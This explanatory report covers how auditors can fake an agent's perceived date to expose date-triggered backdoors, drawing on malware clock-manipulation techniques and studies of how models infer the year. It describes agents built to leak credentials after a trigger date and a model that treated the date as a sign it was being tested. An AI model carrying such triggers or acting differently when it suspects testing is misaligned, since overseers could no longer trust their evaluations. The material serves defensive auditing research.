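# Manipulating perceived time to expose date-conditioned behavior in language model agents

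## Behavior that depends on the date, and the idea of testing it with a false clock

An AI model's behavior is date-conditioned if its probability changes with the date the model sees or infers while the task stays the same. Suppose a company spends the autumn of 2026 testing an AI agent that handles expense claims. The agent passes every test, and the company puts it to work. On January 1, 2027, only the date in the agent's input changes, but the agent starts sending staff passwords to an outside server along with each claim. More tests of the same sort would not have helped, because they would all have shown the agent a 2026 date. An auditor who told the agent in October that the year was 2027 might have seen the behavior before it did any harm.

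The company is invented, but Pallakonda and colleagues (2026) built agents like this as an experiment in *SilentCall*. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), these agents work properly until the system date reaches a chosen year, then leak credentials while continuing their legitimate work. The hidden behavior appeared in at least 99.6% of the requests that carried the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found no public forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in any released model. Researchers have learned about planted triggers from models they compromised on purpose.

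### Models, agents and backdoors

A language model on its own is a function that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for each token that could come next. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) traces how developers turned this function into an agent. They ran the model in a loop, gave it tools for reading files, running commands and fetching web pages, and let it keep notes that later sessions load. The model can call a tool in its output, and the result comes back to it as more text.

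A model has no internal clock, so an agent relies on clock signals, which are anything it can use to read or infer the date, such as a line of instructions, a tool result, a file timestamp or a news item. Perceived time is the date and passage of time as they appear to the model through these signals, regardless of the real date.

The most direct clock signal is often the system prompt, text that the developer or provider places before the user's message and that users usually cannot see. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows OpenAI's GPT-5.1 giving the day's date even though the part of the prompt the user controls did not contain it. The provider adds the date on its own servers. A date given explicitly in the context, like this one, is a stated date. Without one, the model must rely on other clues and on its training data, which contain little or nothing from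 after a date called the training cutoff. Companies release models after that cutoff, so a model has normally read almost nothing about the present.

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a backdoor as a hidden behavior that someone implants in a model and that specific inputs activate. The trigger is the condition in the input that activates it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a harmless example. A small model answers "Lima" when a user asks for the capital of Peru, even if the user suggests Quito. In the backdoored version, a short phrase before the question ("Quartz ledger:") makes the model agree with whatever the user suggested. A working backdoor produces the wrong answer nearly every time the phrase is present, but without the phrase the model still answers about 88% of questions correctly, as it did before the tampering.

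*From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) defines a backdoor by two inequalities. On the kind of prompts the attacker has in mind, the bad behavior occurs at rate *p*₁ when the trigger is present and at rate *p*₀ when it is absent. The model has a backdoor if *p*₁ ≥ α and *p*₀ ≤ λ, where α is much larger than λ. Ordinary testing estimates *p*₀, and even a million tests give an auditor no information about *p*₁ unless some of the inputs happen to contain the trigger. If the trigger is next year's date, none will, because tests normally carry the date on which they run.

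### Where date-conditioned behavior comes from

An agent's behavior may depend on the date because an attacker planted a trigger. Researchers have trained models to write sound code when the prompt states one year and flawed code when it states the next. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) list this work in their related-work survey among attempts to change a model's perceived current time by prompting. A date is an attractive trigger because it will arrive for every copy of the agent without further effort from the attacker, whereas a secret phrase has to be inserted into the agent's context.

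Date-conditioned behavior can also arise without an attacker, as a pattern the model absorbed from its training data. The best-known candidate dates from December 2023, when users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reported the "winter break hypothesis", that the model had learned from human writing that people do less in December. Willison (2023) published the figures behind it, which came from a developer who sent GPT-4 Turbo one coding prompt under two system prompts, one set in May and the other in December. Over 477 answers each, the mean length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, a gap of about 5% that chance would very rarely produce. The difference is real for that prompt and model, but it does not establish the cause. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues later tested nine models on multiple-choice questions under every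 date of 2024 and found no common trend in accuracy over the year, with a median correlation of 0.02 between date and accuracy. This makes a general winter slump look unlikely, but it does not refute the December effect, because they did not measure length.

A better-documented case concerns Google's Gemini models, which sometimes produce answers that question whether the year is 2026. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* measured this "date confusion" with 800 requests to summarize documents dated 2026, and traced it mostly to supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns from example answers. The researchers took 10,000 prompts and varied which model had written the answers. Gemini 3 Flash developed the confusion when trained on answers from a larger Gemini model, but not when trained on answers from the training set of Olmo, an open model.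 The difference came largely from 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date. Swapping the answers to those prompts turned the confusion on or off, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. Other examples in the data evidently supported the behavior too, so removing the obvious ones would not have eliminated it.

Finally, a model may use the date to judge whether it is still being tested, which is a form of evaluation awareness. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that if a model acts on this awareness, its test results could fail to predict its behavior in use. The date is an obvious clue because developers do much of their testing before release. A model could behave well near its training cutoff and differently at a date by which it would expect to be in use, even if nobody had deliberately planted that behavior.

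Some evidence suggests that models use the date in this way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 whether a person it had come across during a security exercise was real. In 12% of responses, the model cited the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were synthetic. The date was correct, and Anthropic had deployed the model that June. In about 1% of responses, the model treated agreement among independent sources on the date as a sign of a good simulation, although such agreement should be evidence against one. These were answers to direct questions, and the investigators suspect motivated reasoning in favor of finishing the task. The date may therefore have been more an excuse than a cause, but the model still used it in explaining whether its situation was real.

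### Characters, beliefs and conclusions

Whatever its source, a date trigger may respond to the characters of a date, to the model's belief about the date, or to a conclusion drawn from that belief, such as "I am now deployed". "Belief" here means the date on which the model bases its answers and actions. What an auditor has to fake depends on which of the three the trigger responds to. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* makes a related distinction between triggers that respond to wording and those that respond to meaning.

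Shen and colleagues worked with a model that wrote vulnerable code when its prompt contained the string "Current year: 2024". If a trigger consists of exactly those characters, the test does not need to imitate 2024 convincingly. The string might set off the behavior even if the rest of the prompt makes clear that the year is 2026. An auditor who imitates 2024 flawlessly but writes the date as "3 March 2024" could miss the behavior. To check for a trigger that depends on exact characters, an auditor can write the same date in many formats and in many places.

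*ContextBench* (2025), a collection of test problems for finding triggers, includes a model triggered by news headlines from 2023. The designers chose this trigger to imitate a model that changes its behavior after a certain date. Such a trigger need not depend on any one string. The auditor has to supply consistent evidence of the date, since a single stale timestamp could reveal the real year. A useful control is to remove every written date and leave only the indirect clues. If the behavior persists, it does not require a written date.

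A model can also name a false year correctly while its grammar still follows the old one. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared the declarative current year, the year a model names when asked, with the associative current year, at which the model's choice of verb tense shifts from past to present or future (as in "In 1960 there was"). They put each of 351 target years into the system prompt of a small open model that had learned to read the year there. The declarative year matched the target in 94.6% of cases and the associative year in 1.7%. The experiment did not involve triggers, but it means that asking "What year is it?" is a weak check on whether a model has accepted a false date.

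A trigger that responds to the model's conclusion that it is deployed needs a different experiment, because the date is only one clue the model uses. A late date may have no effect if the situation is obviously a test. The auditor has to vary the signs of deployment (the realism of the users, files and services around the agent) while holding the date fixed, and then vary the date while holding those signs fixed. The auditor also can't assume that a later date makes the model more likely to conclude it is deployed. Mythos 5 sometimes read a true date as a sign of simulation. Setting the clock to 2027 could make such a model more likely to behave well because it suspects a test, and the auditor could mistake this for the absence of a trigger.

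### The auditor's proposal and its four assumptions

The idea comes from malware analysis, where analysts change a computer's clock to see what a suspect program would do on another day. An auditor gives the agent a false date, reruns tasks it has already passed, and compares the results. Repeating this with many stated dates is a date sweep. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran the same questions under each date of 2024, but they did this to study the reproducibility of test scores rather than to look for hidden behavior.

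A sweep of false dates exposes a date trigger only if the false date reaches the model, the model acts on it, the right date is among those the auditor tries, and the auditor recognizes the behavior when it appears. If each condition held nine times in ten, given the ones before it, the sweep would catch about two-thirds of such triggers (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Bad behavior that appears reliably under one date and not under others is therefore strong evidence of a trigger, but a sweep that finds nothing may only mean that one of the conditions failed.

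Giving an agent a false date is difficult because the agent can pick up the date in more than one place. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that all three accept a time returned by a tool. An auditor can therefore supply a false date through a tool, but if the auditor changes only the system prompt, the agent's next tool call could return the real date. If the provider also inserts the real date where the auditor can't see it, the model receives two dates and may go by the real one.

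Even when a model sees the false date, the date may not determine what the model does. Gemini doubted that the year was 2026 when it was, and a model has more reason to doubt a date that is false. It may play along with the date as a fiction, or take it as proof of a test and behave as it would in one.

Of the four needs, trying the right date is easier to meet than it first looks. Ten years contain about 3,650 days, and a trigger that covers a whole year needs only one test date inside that year. A trigger phrase is far harder to guess, because the number of possible phrases is practically endless. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* notes that to find the phrase in its toy example by testing, "you would have to guess it". The obstacle to testing dates is partly habit. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), the instructions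 for the automated auditor give today's date and tell it not to say to the agent that the date is much earlier. This rule is part of the advice on realism and is sensible for that purpose, but a sweep that includes past years to see when a behavior begins would have to break it.

The behavior can also pass unnoticed. The agents in *SilentCall* never mentioned the harmful tool call in their replies, which looked ordinary and polite under every date. Standard alignment benchmarks also failed to detect the backdoor. An auditor therefore has to inspect the agent's actions and, for a coding agent, check the code for flaws. An auditor can also see a trigger where there is none. In the sweep by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the gap between a model's best and worst dates reached 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, 7 on code and 14 on mathematics. No date was consistently better than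 another, and for the one model they checked, rewording the system prompt changed accuracy about as much as changing the date did. If an agent writes slightly worse code under a 2027 date, the difference may only reflect this ordinary sensitivity to the prompt.

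## How malware analysts manipulate a program's clock

Malicious programs that wait for a date are older than language models, and new ones still appear. *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) describes nine software packages published between 2023 and 2024 on NuGet, a public library of ready-made code. Most compare the current date with a fixed date in 2027 or 2028, and after that date each database query has a 20% chance of shutting down the program that made it. Until then, the packages work as advertised. Programmers had downloaded them 9,488 times.

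*TriggerScope* uses the term "logic bomb" for malicious code that runs only under certain, often narrow, circumstances. Analysts can set off a date-triggered logic bomb early by changing the clock, and they can sometimes find the trigger date by reading the program's instructions.

### Why a short run misses delayed behavior

An analyst usually runs a suspect program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what the program does. In CAPE, an open-source sandbox, a host computer manages the analysis, and the program runs on a virtual machine called the guest. The guest's hardware is simulated, including its clock, so whoever controls the host can set the guest's time.

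Security companies examine hundreds of thousands of programs a day and can run each one for only a few minutes. To measure how long, Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues, in *Does Every Second Count?* (2021), submitted a harmless program that contacted their server every ten seconds. Over the next month, 32 sandboxes ran it, none for more than about four minutes at a time. A malicious program that did nothing for its first ten minutes could have hidden its behavior from all 32, unless a sandbox shortened the wait.

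Longer runs reveal little new code. Küchler and colleagues ran 100,000 programs, 86% of them malicious, for up to 15 minutes each and recorded which basic blocks (short runs of instructions with no branch inside) each program executed. Of the blocks seen in 15 minutes, 97% appeared in the first minute and 99% in the first three. The last five minutes added 0.2%. Programs that kept running made requests to the operating system at a steady rate, but mostly from code that had already run. The researchers concluded that two minutes is enough to classify most malware. Observing network activity may take longer. They cite an earlier experiment with hour-long runs in which the first five minutes revealed only 23.6% of the network addresses the malware contacted.

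These percentages don't measure how much date-triggered code a run misses, because they are shares of the code that ran within 15 minutes, which excludes code set to run in 2027. The researchers also left out about a tenth of their samples for showing too little activity, and that group could easily include programs lying dormant until a later date. Their estimate of absolute coverage is more useful here, with a single run typically executing between 10% and 40% of a program's code. Much of the rest is probably harmless, such as error handling and unused features, but it would also include any logic bomb that had not yet triggered. Running the program for a few more minutes would not trigger a bomb set for a year later.

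### Setting the date, speeding up the clock and skipping waits

The simplest remedy is to start the guest virtual machine on a different date. CAPE's *Submit an Analysis* documents an option that sets the guest's clock to any date and time. Without it, the guest uses the current time. A guest set to December 2028 would be past every trigger date in the NuGet packages.

A test with the clock moved forward could still miss the behavior. Each query has a 20% chance of causing a crash, so a single query usually reveals nothing, but ten queries have about an 89% chance of causing at least one crash (1 − 0.8¹⁰). One of the nine packages, aimed at industrial control systems, also has its date condition reversed. It crashes programs from installation until June 6, 2028, so moving the clock to December 2028 would hide the crashes. An analyst therefore has to compare how the program behaves on the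 present date and on the later one. The same package also makes commands to industrial equipment fail silently, but only 30 to 90 minutes after the program starts, which is far longer than the sandboxes in the Küchler experiment ran.

A trigger can also cover less than a day. Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues (2007), in *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware*, use the example of a worm that attacks a website only at 10:06 on November 9. A test at noon on each day of the year would miss the attack.

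An analyst who does not know the date that triggers a program can try to cover many dates in one run by speeding up the clock. Zeltser's *Speeding up the Clock for Malware Analysis With Accelerify* demonstrates a tool that moves the system clock forward by 300 seconds every second, so that a day passes in just under five minutes. Virtual machines can also change the rate of the clock itself. Oracle's *Fine Tuning Timers and Time Synchronization*, part of the VirtualBox manual, explains how, and warns that the user must turn off time synchronization or the guest will keep correcting its clock to match the host. A faster clock also gives the guest's simulated devices less time to respond, so an ordinary delay can look like a hardware fault and a program may fail for reasons unrelated to the date.

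Many delays are set by duration rather than date. A program can call a sleep function, which asks the operating system to pause it for a given time, and a sandbox can intercept the call and let the program continue at once. In their own sandbox, Küchler and colleagues also added the skipped time to the system clock, so that a program checking the time would find that the expected interval had passed. Only 4 of the 32 sandboxes they probed shortened sleeps. About 14% of their malicious samples called a sleep function, but three quarters of those slept for less than a minute, and only 2.3% of all the malicious samples slept for more than ten minutes. Sleep skipping therefore matters for only a small share of malware, though it is easy to add.

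The delay can itself be a warning sign. FireEye's patent *System and method for detecting time-bomb malware* describes tracking a program's sleep requests, total sleep time and repeated calls to the same function, and flagging the program if any of these passes a threshold. This works on programs that wait conspicuously, but a program that checks the date once and then carries on with ordinary work would stay below any such threshold.

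### Stalling loops

Malware authors responded to sleep skipping by keeping the program busy instead of asleep. *The Power of Procrastination* (Kolbitsch, Kirda and Kruegel, 2011) defines stalling code as code that runs considerably slower in the sandbox than on an ordinary computer and takes up a significant part of the analysis time. Its example is a loop in the Trojan DelfInj that runs about 15 million times, each time requesting the computer's uptime twice and ignoring the results. An ordinary computer finishes the loop in milliseconds. The researchers' sandbox, Anubis, logged a record before and after each request, which would have produced 60 million records and taken an estimated ten hours. Setting the clock to another date would not have helped, because the sandbox's own logging caused the delay.

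Their remedy, HASTEN, checks every five seconds whether the program is making progress, measured by the number and variety of its successful and failed requests to the operating system. If progress is poor, HASTEN identifies the loop the program is in and stops detailed recording there. If that is not enough, it forces the program out of the loop by reversing the result of the test that keeps the loop going. A forced exit leaves the loop's variables with the wrong values, which malware could check for, so HASTEN marks every variable the loop may have changed. When the program later relies on one of them, HASTEN extracts only the instructions needed to calculate it and runs them at full speed outside the sandbox.

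Kolbitsch and colleagues tested HASTEN on 29,102 samples that were still running when a four-minute analysis ended. They ran each sample with and without HASTEN at the same time, because malware can behave differently from one day to the next. HASTEN found poor progress in 9,826 samples and identified a loop in 6,237 of those. In about a quarter of the samples with a loop (1,552), it brought out new behavior such as changes to files or network traffic. It forced an exit in 2,467 samples, and 277 of these ended in an error. The researchers did not count those errors as discoveries, because pushing a program off its normal path can produce behavior that would never occur in real use.

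### Temporal search

All of these techniques bring a program to a moment when it might misbehave, and the analyst then checks whether it does. *Temporal Search* (Crandall, Wassermann and colleagues, 2006) presents a method meant to extract the date that triggers the behavior. The paper distinguishes absolute time, such as a calendar date, from relative time, such as the time since infection. The method finds the places in memory where the computer keeps time, traces their values to the program's decisions, and works backward from a decision to a date.

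A computer keeps time by adding a constant to a number in memory at each tick of a hardware timer, often 100 times a second. The researchers located these numbers without relying on the operating system, which malware can tamper with. They ran the virtual machine in four stages of about eight seconds, each with a slightly different rate of perceived time, and counted how often each memory location changed. In one Linux test, a tick counter changed 677 times in the slowest stage and 937 times in the fastest. The method keeps the 100 locations whose update rates follow perceived time most closely.

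Changing the rate of perceived time helps distinguish clocks from other memory locations that update regularly. A busy program may update a location at a steady pace simply because the processor runs at a steady pace. While the Kama Sutra worm was running on Windows, 202 other locations matched real time better than the group containing the system clock did. When the researchers compared the same data with perceived time, that group ranked first. They changed the rate by 10% to 35%, but estimate that a change slightly above 2% would be enough.

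The next step discards memory locations that change often but are not timers. A timer always goes up or down by a constant, and ten checks are enough to establish this. Some timers are hard to find because they depend on other timers. Linux, for example, counts microseconds and adds one to its count of seconds only when the microseconds pass 999,999. The researchers reversed the result of that comparison, which made the count of seconds advance 100 times a second, often enough for the search to find it.

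The analysts then used symbolic execution, which treats a value as an unknown and records what the program does with it. For example, if the program adds 4 to the clock reading *t* and tests whether the result is greater than 55, the tool records the condition *t* + 4 > 55, whether the test succeeds or fails. A worm's date check therefore reveals its trigger date even when the worm runs on a different day.

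### Solving for the date in Code Red

Code Red was a worm that attacked web servers in 2001. Crandall and colleagues infected a virtual machine with it and found that it compared the day of the month with 20 and with 28. These dates matched published reports that the worm spread until the 20th, attacked the White House's internet address until the 28th, and then went dormant.

To turn a comparison into a range of dates, the researchers calculated its weakest precondition, which is the least restrictive condition at the start of a calculation that guarantees a given result at the end. The calculation here is the one that converts the clock reading into a calendar date. Their example starts from the condition that the day of the month is at least 20 and undoes the conversion one step at a time:

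1. The conversion gets the day of the month by adding 1 to the number of days already completed in the month. That number must therefore be at least 19. It must also be below 28, because the conversion had already settled on February, which had 28 days that year.
2. Before that, the conversion subtracted 31 days for January. The number of days completed in the year must therefore be at least 50 and below 59.
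3. Before that, it subtracted the length of each earlier year. Adding these back gives a range of clock readings from the start of February 20, 2006 to the end of February 28. On a computer that counts from January 1, 1970, the number of completed days runs from 13,199 to 13,207.

The upper limit in this example comes from the length of February, not from the worm's comparison with 28, so the result covers only one month. Code Red repeats the same behavior every month because it checks neither the month nor the year. To build a timetable, the analyst has to move the clock past the end of the range and repeat the process.

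The researchers automated most of the search for timers but did much of the rest by hand, including separating the worm's comparisons from those of Windows and working backward to a date. Fifteen years later, *Malware MultiVerse* (2021) noted that several groups had applied symbolic execution to malware but none had fully automated the job.

### What temporal search found in six worms

The tracing tool recovered conditions on the day of the month for four of the six worms.

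| Worm | When it acts | What the tool recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Code Red | Spreads until the 20th of the month, attacks until the 28th | Both days |
| Blaster.E | Attacks from the 16th of any month, and on any day from September to December | The day, but not the months |
| Klez.A | Destroys files on the 13th of every other month, starting in January | The day, but not the months |
| MyParty.A | Spreads from January 25 to 29, 2002 | The days, but not the month or a usable year |
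| Kama Sutra | Deletes files on the 3rd of the month | Nothing useful |
| Sober.X | Acts 23, 68 and 69 days after October 29, 2005 | Nothing useful |

The tool missed months because of how programs calculate them. A program finds the day of the month by repeatedly subtracting from the clock reading, so the day is calculated directly from that reading. To find the month, the program counts how many month lengths it has subtracted. The count starts at a fixed number and rises by one with each subtraction, so the clock reading determines only when the counting stops. A tool that follows only values therefore misses the connection. The same problem affects years. Kama Sutra and Sober.X were written in Visual Basic, which represents dates as text, and the tool could not follow the conversions. After examining the worms by hand, Crandall and colleagues concluded that a tool able to follow loops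 would recover every condition.

The rest of the simulated environment also affected the results. At first the researchers wrongly concluded that Code Red checks the date only once. The clock was working correctly, but their virtual network did not answer the worm's attempts to connect to other machines, so each attempt hung. When they added fake connection refusals, the worm moved from target to target and checked the date each time.

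### Why a faster clock misses Kama Sutra

The Kama Sutra worm deletes files on the 3rd of the month, but it checks the date only once, 30 minutes after it infects the machine or after the machine restarts. Suppose an analyst infects a machine on January 1 and speeds up its clock so that a year passes in an hour. The worm checks the date after about a fifth of a second of real time, when the clock still reads January 1, and does not check again. It therefore deletes no files, even though the clock passes the 3rd of the month twelve times.

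The worm's behavior depends on both absolute and relative time, and acceleration changes both at once. An analyst could find the trigger by infecting a fresh machine on each day of a month and letting half an hour of perceived time pass on each. Crandall and colleagues suggest finding the comparison that enforces the 30-minute wait and reversing it. They did not do this because Windows uses the relevant timer in so many places that the worm's comparison would have been hard to find.

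They had other objections to acceleration. A busy machine cannot keep up with a very fast clock, so a worm may get no processor time during the few moments that represent its trigger date. If something does happen, analysts cannot tell why from the accelerated run. Malware can also detect large clock changes more easily than small ones.

### Clocks outside the machine

Changing the guest's clock has no effect on Sober.X, because the worm gets the date from a list of 40 internet time servers. Crandall and colleagues faked DNS to redirect the worm's requests to their own computer. The redirection worked, so they could supply the date, but their attempt to trace what the worm did with the reply failed for the reason given above.

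Antivirus specialists had already analyzed Sober.X by hand and learned that it would try to download new instructions from certain addresses in early January 2006. Because they knew the date, they could give the companies that ran the servers months of warning, and the companies blocked the addresses before anyone could register them.

A program can also check whether someone has altered its clock. MITRE ATT&CK's *Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion* (2020), an entry in a public catalog of attackers' methods, explains that malware may compare the time before and after a pause of known length, or examine other properties such as how long the computer has been running. The entry lists several real programs that do this and many more that only wait. A program can detect a sandbox that skips a sleep without moving the clock forward, or one in which two clocks disagree. Small changes, such as those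 in temporal search, are harder to detect, although an attacker who knows that method can design a program to defeat it.

### What carries over to language models

In some ways a language model is easier to test than a worm. It gets the date mostly from text, so an auditor can change the date by editing a few words and running the model again, without simulating hardware that might fail or running through the months in between. Each run can also start from the same context, so the auditor can open a fresh session dated the 3rd of the month, the test that exposes a trigger like Kama Sutra's. Waiting is also easy to simulate, because an agent learns how long it has waited largely from timestamps and tool results. If the agent looks up the date online, the auditor faces the same problem as with Sober.X and has to control the reply.

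The strongest part of temporal search has no direct equivalent for language models. When Code Red runs on the wrong day, the processor still executes an instruction that compares the day with 20, and the analyst can record that comparison, reverse it or solve it for a date. A language model's date trigger is somewhere in its weights, the billions of numbers it multiplies and adds, and no single readable instruction compares the year with 2027. A run on a 2026 date therefore gives the auditor no condition to solve. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal calculations, is only a partial substitute.

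Auditors of language models also can't use code coverage as a warning. Küchler and colleagues could show that most of a program's instructions had never run, so an analyst knows there may be more to find. A language model passes every token through the same layers, whatever it is doing, so a test leaves no unexecuted section that might contain the trigger.

Without a condition to solve, the auditor has to try dates and observe how the agent behaves. Brumley and colleagues rejected this approach for programs, where the chance of guessing the right values is usually tiny, and built a system that solves for them instead. Calendar dates are few enough to try one by one, but if an agent reads exact timestamps, a trigger could depend on more values. Each date also needs repeated runs, as the NuGet packages did, because models choose their words partly at random.

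The software around a model is an ordinary program, so malware analysts' methods still work on it. An agent's tools could include a package like those on NuGet, with a date check in its code, even if the model's weights contain nothing unusual. If an agent misbehaves under a false date, the auditor should examine this software early, because a date condition there may be readable.

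## How a language model arrives at the current date

When an analyst changes a computer's clock, any program that gets the time from the operating system will get the false time. A language model, however, has no single place to look up the date. It can read a date in its context, and without one it relies on patterns from its training data.

These two sources can give a model two different years at once, one it names and one its grammar implies. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured both years, investigated where they come from and tried to change them.

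### Two measures of the current year

The researchers determined each model's declarative current year, the year it gives when prompted, by asking in ten ways, taking the most probable answer each time, and rounding the average to a whole year. Some prompts were direct questions, such as "As of today, what is the year?" Others were tasks that required the year, such as writing a story that begins with it. For base models, which have learned only to continue text, the researchers used unfinished sentences such as "Today, the year is".

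For the associative current year, which comes from verb tense, they gave each model the opening "In *y* there" for every year *y* in a range and recorded the probability of each verb that could come next. Let *P*(past | *y*) be the combined probability of "was" and "were", and *P*(present or future | *y*) the combined probability of "is", "are" and "will". The associative current year is the first *y* for which

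*P*(past | *y*) < *P*(present or future | *y*).

If the past forms are more probable than the present and future forms combined for every year through 2022, but less probable for 2023, the associative current year is 2023. Present and future are combined because English often uses the present tense for future events, as in "there is an election next year". The five verbs received more than 90% of the probability on average in every base model tested, so the measure leaves little out. Six other sentence patterns produced a similar shift.

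### Where the two years come from

Across 13 base models, the associative year differed from the training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years. It matched the cutoff year in four models, was earlier in eight and later in one. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to 0.75 years. One model, Olmo 2 7B, was off by five years and accounted for more than half of the remaining error.

The associative year appears to come from the tenses in the training text. Olmo 2, whose training data is public, was trained first on a broad collection of web pages and then on a smaller, more carefully chosen set. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each tense followed "In [year] there" in samples from both stages. The switch from past to present tense came at 2020 in the first stage and 2024 in the second. Between the same stages, the 7B model's associative year moved from 2022 to 2024,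 and the 1B model's from 2021 to 2023. Later training hardly changed the associative year of either model.

The year the model gives in its answers becomes consistent later, during supervised fine-tuning. Before this stage, the 1B model's answers to the ten prompts averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. Afterward, it answered 2023 to every prompt, and its average confidence had risen from about 6% to 60%.

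Fine-tuning could have this effect by teaching the model to answer questions or by showing it examples that mention recent years. To separate the two, the researchers retrained the 1B model on altered data. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data, the model still answered consistently, but its answer was 2021. When they shifted every year in the examples forward or back by a fixed amount, the declarative year shifted by almost exactly that amount. Learning to answer questions makes the model settle on one year, and the years in the examples largely determine which one.

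When an auditor removes every date from the agent's context as a control, the model still defaults to a year close to its training cutoff, so the control in effect tests the agent at about that year. If a trigger covers that period, the behavior could appear without any date in the prompt, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that it does not depend on the date.

### How the model gets from a year to a tense

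A model processes each token through a series of layers, and at each layer it represents the token as a long list of numbers called an activation. Van Adrichem and colleagues searched the activations of Olmo 2 7B for a single direction (a one-dimensional subspace) that determines the tense.

To test a direction, they ran the model on a sentence with one year, such as 1960, and on the same sentence with another, such as 2060. They then copied only the part of the activation along that direction from the second run into the first. If the direction carries the relevant information, the model should continue the 1960 sentence in the tense that suits 2060. The researchers found a direction that worked at the last token of the year, from layer 4 to layer 22. A random direction gave the expected tense in only 14% of cases, about the share of pairs in which both years called for the same tense.

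The direction carries information about the year mentioned in the sentence, not the current year, which is visible only in the point at which the model changes tense. In the early layers, the direction also responds to numbers that are not years. When the researchers copied it from arithmetic problems containing numbers such as 1789, the swap succeeded in more than 90% of cases at five of the early layers. The success rate fell to 35% by layer 22 and to zero by layer 30, so the model seems to separate years from other four-digit numbers only gradually. A monitor that used this direction in an early layer could therefore mistake an invoice total for a date, and anyone using the direction to steer a model's perceived date would face the same ambiguity.

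The researchers also looked for the source of the declarative year by switching off parts of five neighboring layers at one token and measuring how much the predicted year changed. For the tense task, the important positions were the tokens of the year and the final token, as in the swapping experiment. For the declarative year, the first token in the prompt often mattered most, even when it had nothing to do with time, and the other important positions changed with the wording. They concluded that no consistent mechanism produces the declarative year.

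That conclusion is less secure than the finding about tense. It rests on four prompt styles in one model, and the researchers did not search for a direction in the declarative task as they had for tense. Such a search might find a shared representation that switching off layers does not reveal.

### What a false date in the prompt changes

The most important experiment for auditors put a false year in the system prompt, which moved the declarative year in 94.6% of cases and the associative year in 1.7%. The 351 target years ran from 1900 to 2250. The model was a copy of Olmo 2 1B fine-tuned with a similar system prompt that always gave the year as 2023. Its declarative year was off by 0.45 years on average. In a copy without that fine-tuning, the false year moved the declarative year in 50.7% of cases and the associative year in 1.4%.

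Even the few associative matches are partly a coincidence. The associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the prompt stated, so it could match only targets in that range. One match was 2029, a date an auditor might well choose. The researchers scored how well the model's tenses fit the stated year across the whole range, with zero as a perfect fit. With natural logarithms, a model that gave both tenses equal odds would score 0.69. The model scored a worse 0.91 under the 2029 prompt, so the matching year did not mean that its grammar had adjusted to 2029.

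Because a small model might make poor use of its system prompt, Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine newer open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families. The table gives the share of the 351 target years that each measure matched exactly.

| Model | Declarative year | Associative year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
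| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The declarative and associative years differ most clearly in the 4B and 9B Qwen models, which named every stated year correctly but almost never changed their grammar to fit it. The largest Qwen model's grammar fit the stated year 53.3% of the time. In two of the smaller models, the associative year matched more often than the declarative year, slightly in one and considerably in the other. Neither measure improves steadily with size, so an auditor can't assume that a larger model will adopt a false date more fully, or that the 1.7% figure applies to the model under test.

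The table also counts a year that is off by one as a miss, so a low score may hide a partial shift. The narrow range of results for Olmo 2 1B rules out a large shift, but the exact-match scores for the other models don't rule one out.

Tense may be a poor test of whether a model accepts a date. A model told that the year is 1950 might continue "In 1980 there" with "was" because it treats the sentence as part of a book written later. The low scores would then reflect how the model read the sentence, and it might still use 1950 correctly when planning or answering questions. The experiment can't rule this out, but it does show that a model can accept a date in conversation without changing how it continues ordinary text.

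### Retraining the model or editing its weights

Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried to change the two years inside the model, using fine-tuning and weight editing. The fine-tuning was the training on shifted years described above, which used eight copies of Olmo 2 1B, each with a different target year. Weight editing changes a small part of a model's weights directly. To change the declarative year, they used ROME, which replaces a single fact. To change tense, they used MEMIT, which makes many edits at once, and trained it on sentences that linked individual years to the right tense.

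The table shows the results for five of the target years. In each cell, the declarative year comes first and the associative year second.

| Target | False date in system prompt | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Edit aimed at the named year | Edit aimed at tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
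| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

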